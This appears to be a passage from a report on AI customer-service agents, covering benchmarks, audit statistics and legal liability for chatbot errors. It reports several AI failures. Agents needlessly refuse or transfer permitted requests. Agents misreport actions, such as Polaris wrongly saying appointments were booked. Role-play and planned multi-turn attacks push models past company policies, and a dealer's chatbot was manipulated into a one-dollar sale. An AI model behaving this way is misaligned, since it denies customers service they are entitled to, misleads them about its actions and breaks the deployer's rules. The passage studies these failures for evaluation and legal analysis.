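The gap between 98% here and 13.8% in *CXBench* comes partly from stronger models and partly from a looser definition of a pass. *CXBench* would fail an agent for skipping a minor step, whereas PatientAgentBench could still rate it "adequate". For example, some agents built on Claude models told a patient that her appointment was on 2 July when the tool had booked 3 July. This error kept otherwise good conversations from the top score but didn't necessarily fail them.

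Agents did worst at triage because they often treated a refill as clerical work and asked no clinical questions first, even when the patient took several interacting drugs. Such an agent would put the semaglutide customer at risk if she asked for her refill without mentioning the double dose. Agents handled obvious emergencies better, but even the strongest sometimes recognised suicidal thoughts and failed to give the 988 crisis line number. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend that software provide crisis numbers automatically instead of relying on the model's reasoning.

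When the researchers added clinical screening and safety principles to an agent's instructions without changing its model, its pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every dimension.

The judges' scores came within one point of clinicians' scores in 79% to 93% of sampled conversations, about as close as clinicians came to one another. On clinical safety, the judges were almost a point stricter than the clinicians. However, both judges were also among the systems tested, and they ranked first and second.

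Using this benchmark for a customer service agent also raises a legal problem. Agents score higher for assessing symptoms and recommending a level of care, which state law may reserve for clinicians and the FDA may regulate as a medical device function. A pharmacy's agent that asks one screening question and then transfers the patient might score worse while staying more clearly within the law.

### Agents on the phone

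Voice agents do worse than text agents on the same kind of task. *τ-Voice* (2026) adapted the τ-bench approach to spoken conversations. GPT-5 completed 85% of the 278 tasks by text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with background noise and varied accents. Testing an agent only by text chat therefore doesn't show how well it will work over the phone.

*VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), from a company that sells simulation software, tested 14 voice systems on calls from simulated households to an energy supplier. Each household had several requests. The systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of the calls. A television in the background disrupted most of them. Agents failed more often when changing the account than when verifying the caller. Callers often accepted an incorrect result, so satisfaction ratings like those eHealth published for Alice can't show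 that an agent did what it was supposed to do.

Voice agents can also make errors that a text transcript may not show. An agent can have the correct confirmation code in its text but misread it aloud, so *EVA-Bench* (2026) checks the audio itself. A patient who wrote down the wrong code would find out only when she tried to use it.

### Customers who push back

Most of these simulated customers cooperate, but real ones may argue, plead or try to trick the agent. For *PluralisticBehaviorSuite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 company policies for 30 industries and put each policy in the model's instructions. They tested 1,100 prohibitions in three ways. First, a customer asked directly for something forbidden. Second, the customer made a few permitted requests before the forbidden one. Third, another language model, with five strategies to try, planned a conversation of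 up to seven turns to get the agent to break the rule.

| Model | Direct request | After permitted requests | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% |

The percentages show the share of tests in which the model clearly broke the policy. A planned attack counted as successful if any one of five strategies worked. A few extra turns made almost no difference to most models, so they broke the rules because of pressure rather than the length of the conversation. Role-play was among the most effective strategies. For example, a customer might ask a pharmacy's agent to write a scene in which a pharmacist tells a patient what to do after a double dose. The Spotlight PA reporter used a similar tactic on the chatbots' doctor characters.

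These models are old and had no tools or outside checks, so the percentages are probably too high for a current agent with a verifier. On a sample of 26 responses, the judge also agreed less with human annotators (kappa 0.51) than they did with each other (0.73). Even so, a company that tests its prohibitions only with direct requests is likely to overestimate how well they hold.

### Needless refusals and transfers

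An agent can avoid breaking rules by doing very little. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, includes 165 tasks with something the agent must not do or change. The model that respected these limits most often did so in 95.2% of the tasks but ranked 14th overall. Varshney and colleagues didn't test whether models refused requests that the policy allowed, so an agent that refused everything would have scored perfectly.

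Needless transfers to staff are a related problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) counts a transfer as unnecessary if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. In its example, a shop customer asks for a refund as a gift card after the agent has already submitted an exchange that sends the refund to PayPal. The policy allows only one exchange per order, so a member of staff would have to refuse the request too.

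Models differ greatly in how readily they hand a decision to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) estimated how confident each model had to be before it acted alone. The thresholds of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini differed by 38 percentage points, and neither a model's size nor its design predicted its threshold. A company that switches models could therefore see transfers rise or fall sharply even if its rules stay the same. Telling the models what a mistake and a human review would each cost, and letting them reason at length, brought their decisions close to the best possible. The tests used yes-or-no predictions with known costs, which are simpler than deciding whether to transfer a customer who may be ill.

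Some agents do well on both kinds of error. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions distressed customers and routes them to the right team. More than 90% of its transfers were necessary, and it made more than 90% of the necessary transfers. If 500 of 10,000 customers needed a person, an agent that scored exactly 90% on both measures would transfer 450 of them, miss the other 50, and transfer 50 customers needlessly.

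A company can measure both errors by writing its tests in pairs. In one version, the husband asks about the parcel without his wife's permission, and in the other, she has recorded her permission. An agent passes the pair only if it refuses the first request and grants the second.

### From test scores to daily calls

An agent that follows the rules on 98% of calls and takes 10,000 calls a day breaks them on 200 calls a day, or 73,000 a year. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) gives a live example from the company behind Polaris, a healthcare voice agent. In the company's own audit, Polaris wrongly told patients that it had booked an appointment in 0.49% of scheduling interactions. A verifier that checked bookings during the call cut this to 0.13%. Over 10,000 such calls, the number of patients misinformed would fall from 49 to 13.

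Rates this low are hard to confirm. Suppose a company audits 3,000 randomly chosen calls and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. When an audit finds no violations, dividing three by the number of calls audited gives approximately this limit. A company that handles 10,000 calls a day could still have about ten violations a day after a clean audit, and a single violation in the sample would raise the limit to about 0.16%. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) cites more than 500 million US calls to verify insurance benefits in 2024, so a violation rate of 0.1% across those calls would mean more than 500,000 violations a year.

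The calculation assumes that the rule applies to every call in the sample. Patients mention symptoms in only 2.74% of Polaris's scheduling calls, so 3,000 random calls would include about 82 where they do. If the agent handled all 82 correctly, the company could conclude only that the agent mishandles fewer than about 3.6% of such calls. To lower that upper limit to 0.1%, auditors would need 3,000 calls in which a patient mentions symptoms, which would take about 11 days to collect at 10,000 calls a day.

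The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every violation. A language model could read all 3,000 calls cheaply, but it would make mistakes too. Suppose 60 of the calls contain a violation and the model is as accurate as the judge in *CXBench* was on its 120 expert-graded runs. It would flag about 54 of the 60, along with roughly 435 calls without violations. Staff would then review nearly 500 calls, and the model would still miss about six violations.

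### How human staff compare

Perfect compliance isn't a fair standard for agents if human staff don't reach it either, but few tests compare the two directly. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a test of complaint handling, lists the lack of a human baseline among its limitations. Neither *CXBench* nor PatientAgentBench gave its tasks to human staff.

Some older tests show how often human staff gave correct information. In 2004 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, made 420 test calls to the 1-800-MEDICARE helpline. Staff answered 61% of the calls accurately and 29% inaccurately, and the remaining callers got no answer. That year GAO also tested call centres that answer doctors' questions about Medicare, and only 4% of 300 answers were both correct and complete. In 2016 the *Chicago Tribune* presented prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations at 255 pharmacies, and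 52% dispensed the drugs without mentioning the risk.

These results suggest that people can be poor at following detailed rules, especially under a standard as strict as *CXBench*'s. They don't show that an AI agent would do better, because the questions, rules and scoring were all different. A company can compare the two by giving its staff and its agent the same test calls and grading both against the same rule cards. How the errors are distributed also matters, because an employee who misunderstands the rule on written confirmation will omit the notice only on her own calls, while an agent with the same mistake in its instructions may omit it on every call until someone corrects the instructions.

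## Who answers for the agent's mistakes

When a pharmacy's employee gives a customer wrong information, the pharmacy usually has to answer for it. Some companies have argued that a chatbot is different, because nobody at the company chose its words. The case for holding the company responsible anyway rests on three premises:

1. The agent speaks on the company's behalf, so its statements count as the company's own.
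2. The customer reasonably relies on what it tells her.
3. The company chose to use the agent and could have checked it.

A customer who wants compensation generally has to prove all three, as well as her loss, while a regulator often needs to prove only the first. If a bank's agent omits a notice that Regulation E requires, the bank has broken the rule even if the customer lost nothing.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

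The best-known ruling on who answers for a chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

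Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This famous defence is his interpretation of the airline's argument. He called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for all the information on its website.

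Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Rivers awarded C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The damages roughly match the discount the chatbot had described. That amount is generous, because such damages normally put customers where they would have been without the false statement, and Moffatt said that meant not taking the flights.

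The decision does not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and neither side argued the law in depth. In Daly's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an email thread among academic lawyers, Steve Hedley called the ruling a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian lawyer's commentary, treats it as a small step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools.

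### Later rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm, Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. When asked, the company's chatbot had said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had completed that training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, published the judgment.

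Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its source material contained no false claims about the doctors. The court held that the answers were still the company's own commercial conduct, because the company decided to run the chatbot and set its limits. As evidence of that control, the court noted how easily the company stopped the false answers after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for a specialist doctor.

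That evidence is weaker than it looks, since any error is easier to prevent once someone has pointed it out. The court also found that Aesthetify should have foreseen the question before launch, because people choosing a cosmetic doctor want to know about training. This reasoning is more persuasive, but it wouldn't cover a question nobody could have expected. The association sought an injunction, so it didn't have to prove that anyone had relied on the answers or lost money. The ruling was not final as of June, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, which is unrelated to the Medicare agency. The court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

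A Chinese court reached a different result on different facts. A man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, and the chatbot described a campus that didn't exist. It told him he would receive 100,000 yuan if its information was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, and the court dismissed his claim in January 2026. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the court held that the promise did not express the provider's intent and that an AI can't legally be anyone's agent or representative.

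That reasoning gives little help to a pharmacy whose agent misstates the pharmacy's refund policy. Liang's chatbot answered questions about somebody else's university, whereas Air Canada used its chatbot to explain its own fares to customers. If an AI has no legal standing, a company also can't blame it as though it were a third party.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US ruling as of June. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, a customer can form a binding contract through a company's program even if no employee knew about it.

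### Contradictions, disclaimers and tricks

A company can be liable for its agent's wrong answer even if its website gives the right one. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its site, but Rivers rejected this because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more reliable than another. Aesthetify also lost, although its website described the doctors accurately. The company's position is stronger if the customer actually knew the correct rule, for example because a pharmacist had just told her.

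A business's legal position may improve if a formal contract governs the matter. If an insurer's agent tells a member that her policy covers Wegovy when the policy excludes it, the agent's answer probably doesn't change the policy. She might recover only what she lost by believing the answer, such as the cost of a prescription she wouldn't otherwise have filled.

A business can use a disclaimer that "answers may be wrong" to argue that relying on its chatbot was unreasonable. In June 2026 a Munich court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defences that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The Hamm court said that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed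 a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it.

The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, argues that in ordinary conversation, someone who warns that he could be wrong, and then is, still owes an apology. If he is seriously worried that a statement is false, he should retract it or not make it.

A specific warning, such as "I can't confirm prices, so check the total before you pay," should work better than a general one because it tells the customer what to check and when. If a pharmacy invites customers to manage refills through an agent but tells them to believe nothing it says about refills, it gives them no practical way to protect themselves. A disclaimer also doesn't remove a statutory duty. If the agent reveals a woman's prescription to her husband, a warning about possible mistakes doesn't make the disclosure lawful. *Moffatt* left contractual disclaimers largely untested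 because Air Canada relied on its conditions of carriage without submitting the relevant text.

A customer who manipulates the agent can't reasonably rely on the result. In December 2023 a man instructed a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said and call each reply legally binding. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour the deal, and no court considered it. But contract law generally doesn't let a buyer enforce an offer he knows is a mistake.

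The Hamm court expressly left open whether a company answers for errors that a user provokes with slanted questions. Any such exception should be narrow, because anxious people often ask leading questions. The semaglutide customer might well write, "It's fine to take it tonight, isn't it?" Manipulation is also no defence against someone who took no part in it, so the pharmacy still has to answer to the wife if her husband tricks the agent into naming her drug.

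An innocent customer who benefits from a mistake has a better claim. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay 5000 Extra for Used X3*, a Toronto dealership's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 because it had confused what she owed with what the dealership was willing to pay. The dealership honoured the offer after CBC News called, so nobody ruled on whether it had to.

### Deployer, vendor and model provider

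The customer usually knows only the business that deploys the agent, and regulators hold that business to its duties even if another company built the agent. Guidance from the CMA, Britain's competition and consumer regulator, takes this position. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if someone else supplies it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but it explains consumer law that is. US bank regulators took the same position on outsourcing in 2023, and Medicare plans remain responsible for what their contractors do.

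A vendor may also be directly liable, for example as a HIPAA business associate. Otherwise, the contract largely determines how the companies share the cost. The deployer typically supplies the policies and chooses what the agent may do, the vendor builds the software around the model, and the model provider trains the model. An outdated refund page is therefore the deployer's fault, while an identity check that lets an unverified caller through may be the vendor's. If the model fails to follow a clear instruction, the deployer may want to blame the model provider, but providers usually promise little about accuracy in their terms.

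An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses from certain claims. Its value depends on which claims it covers, whether it is capped, and whether the vendor can pay. Suppose a pharmacy pays its vendor $200,000 a year, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees. If the vendor's opt-out code fails and the agent makes 10,000 unlawful calls, the pharmacy owes at least $5 million under the TCPA and can recover only $200,000 from the vendor.

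Insurance may not cover the agent's mistakes. General liability policies cover injuries but often exclude professional services, and a professional liability policy may cover only advice from licensed staff. If the agent tells a customer to inject after a double dose, each insurer could say the other is responsible. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) lists insurers, courts and regulators among those making businesses pay for chatbot errors. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers both wrong answers and wrong actions by the agent.

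An injured customer might instead claim that the agent is a defective product, which in many places lets her win without proving carelessness. In the United States, most such chatbot suits have been against AI companies for mental health harms. The Hangzhou court treated AI output as a service, according to Sixth Tone, so users there must prove fault and actual harm.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers injury and property damage, but not purely financial losses like Moffatt's. It may not cover all bad advice either. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper did not become a defective product by wrongly telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Lawyers will have to argue over whether an agent's wrong answer about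 a dose is faulty software or faulty information.

### What to keep, and for how long

Air Canada lost part of its case for lack of evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline also produced no evidence of the real bereavement fare, so the tribunal inferred that the evidence wouldn't have helped the airline and accepted the figure an employee had given Moffatt by phone. A company that wants to defend its agent needs records for each point in dispute.

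| Point in dispute | Useful record |
|---|---|
| What the agent told the customer | Full transcript and tool calls, plus audio if the wording is contested |
| What else she could see | The notices and linked pages as they appeared that day |
| Whether the company took care | Dated test results, including failures and what staff did about them |
| Whether it reacted quickly | Complaints, the time staff found the error, and the time they fixed it |
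| Who caused the error | Contracts, and the versions of the model, prompt and policy documents |

The same records can be used against the company. A complaint log may show that staff knew about a wrong answer for six weeks before they corrected it. But a company without test results has little evidence to rebut a finding like that of Rivers, who inferred carelessness from little more than the error itself.

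Privacy law gives companies reason to delete transcripts. Every stored transcript is health data that a thief can take, as the breach at the transcription company Perry Johnson showed, and European law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. HIPAA requires companies to keep certain compliance documents for six years but sets no general period for call transcripts. Companies may still need transcripts as evidence if a customer sues, and customers often have two or three years to sue for negligence and longer over a written contract.

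A company can reduce the conflict by keeping different records for different periods. It can delete most audio within weeks and keep a short log of identity checks, notices and confirmations for years. But this log won't settle a case like *Moffatt*, because it doesn't contain the sentence that misled the customer. Masking health details can also destroy evidence, since a transcript without the words "doubled last week's dose" makes a dangerous answer look harmless. Conversations about symptoms, coverage or complaints therefore warrant full, encrypted storage, with access limited to a few people, until the deadline for suing has passed. Routine questions, such as those about parking, don't need this treatment. Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting anything relevant.

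### Whether AI needs its own rules

One view is that existing law is enough, because it binds the company whatever tool the company uses. *Moffatt* and the two German rulings applied law that predates language models. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) describes a guide that the regulator of US national banks published in November. The guide tells examiners how to check banks' AI and adds no new rules.

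The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator, similarly warned banks in *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023) that they could be liable if their chatbots failed to comply with federal consumer law, and that customers unable to get support could suffer widespread harm. The report never had legal force, and the bureau stated in a footnote that it did not intend to impose obligations. The bureau has since changed course, withdrawing 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025 by NCLC's (2025) count, and its acting director has described reversing the previous leadership's "overreach". The chatbot report isn't listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but a bank should treat it as a historical document and look to the underlying statutes for its duties.

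The opposing view is based on scale, but customers struggle to enforce their rights over small sums with or without AI. If an agent wrongly tells 2,000 customers that they can't have a $40 refund, the company keeps $80,000, and hardly anyone will sue over $40. Moffatt paid C$125 in fees and waited 15 months from the booking for a decision. In Hamm, though, a consumer association got the false answers banned without finding a single victim. American customers have class actions, but many companies' terms force them into individual arbitration.

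The difficulty of tracing errors is a better argument for new rules. Aesthetify argued that nobody could tell whether the question, the data or missing safeguards had caused the false answers. That didn't matter in an injunction case, but it matters to a patient who must prove negligence, because the company and its vendors hold all the evidence. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows the defendant to dispute causation and foreseeability or blame another company, and the law doesn't give the patient the logs. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made evidence about high-risk AI easier to obtain, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's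 revised product liability rules give injured people some of the same help.

Other recent AI rules add duties that older law mostly lacks. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes or call them back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Colorado's Department of Law has adopted AI rules that cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

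Ordinary law already handles fairly well the question of who should answer for an agent's mistakes, often with fewer gaps than a statute about AI. California's AB 3030, for example, covers a clinic's agent but not a retail pharmacy's, while negligence law applies to both. The case for AI-specific rules is strongest where they address a particular gap, such as access to a person or to the evidence.
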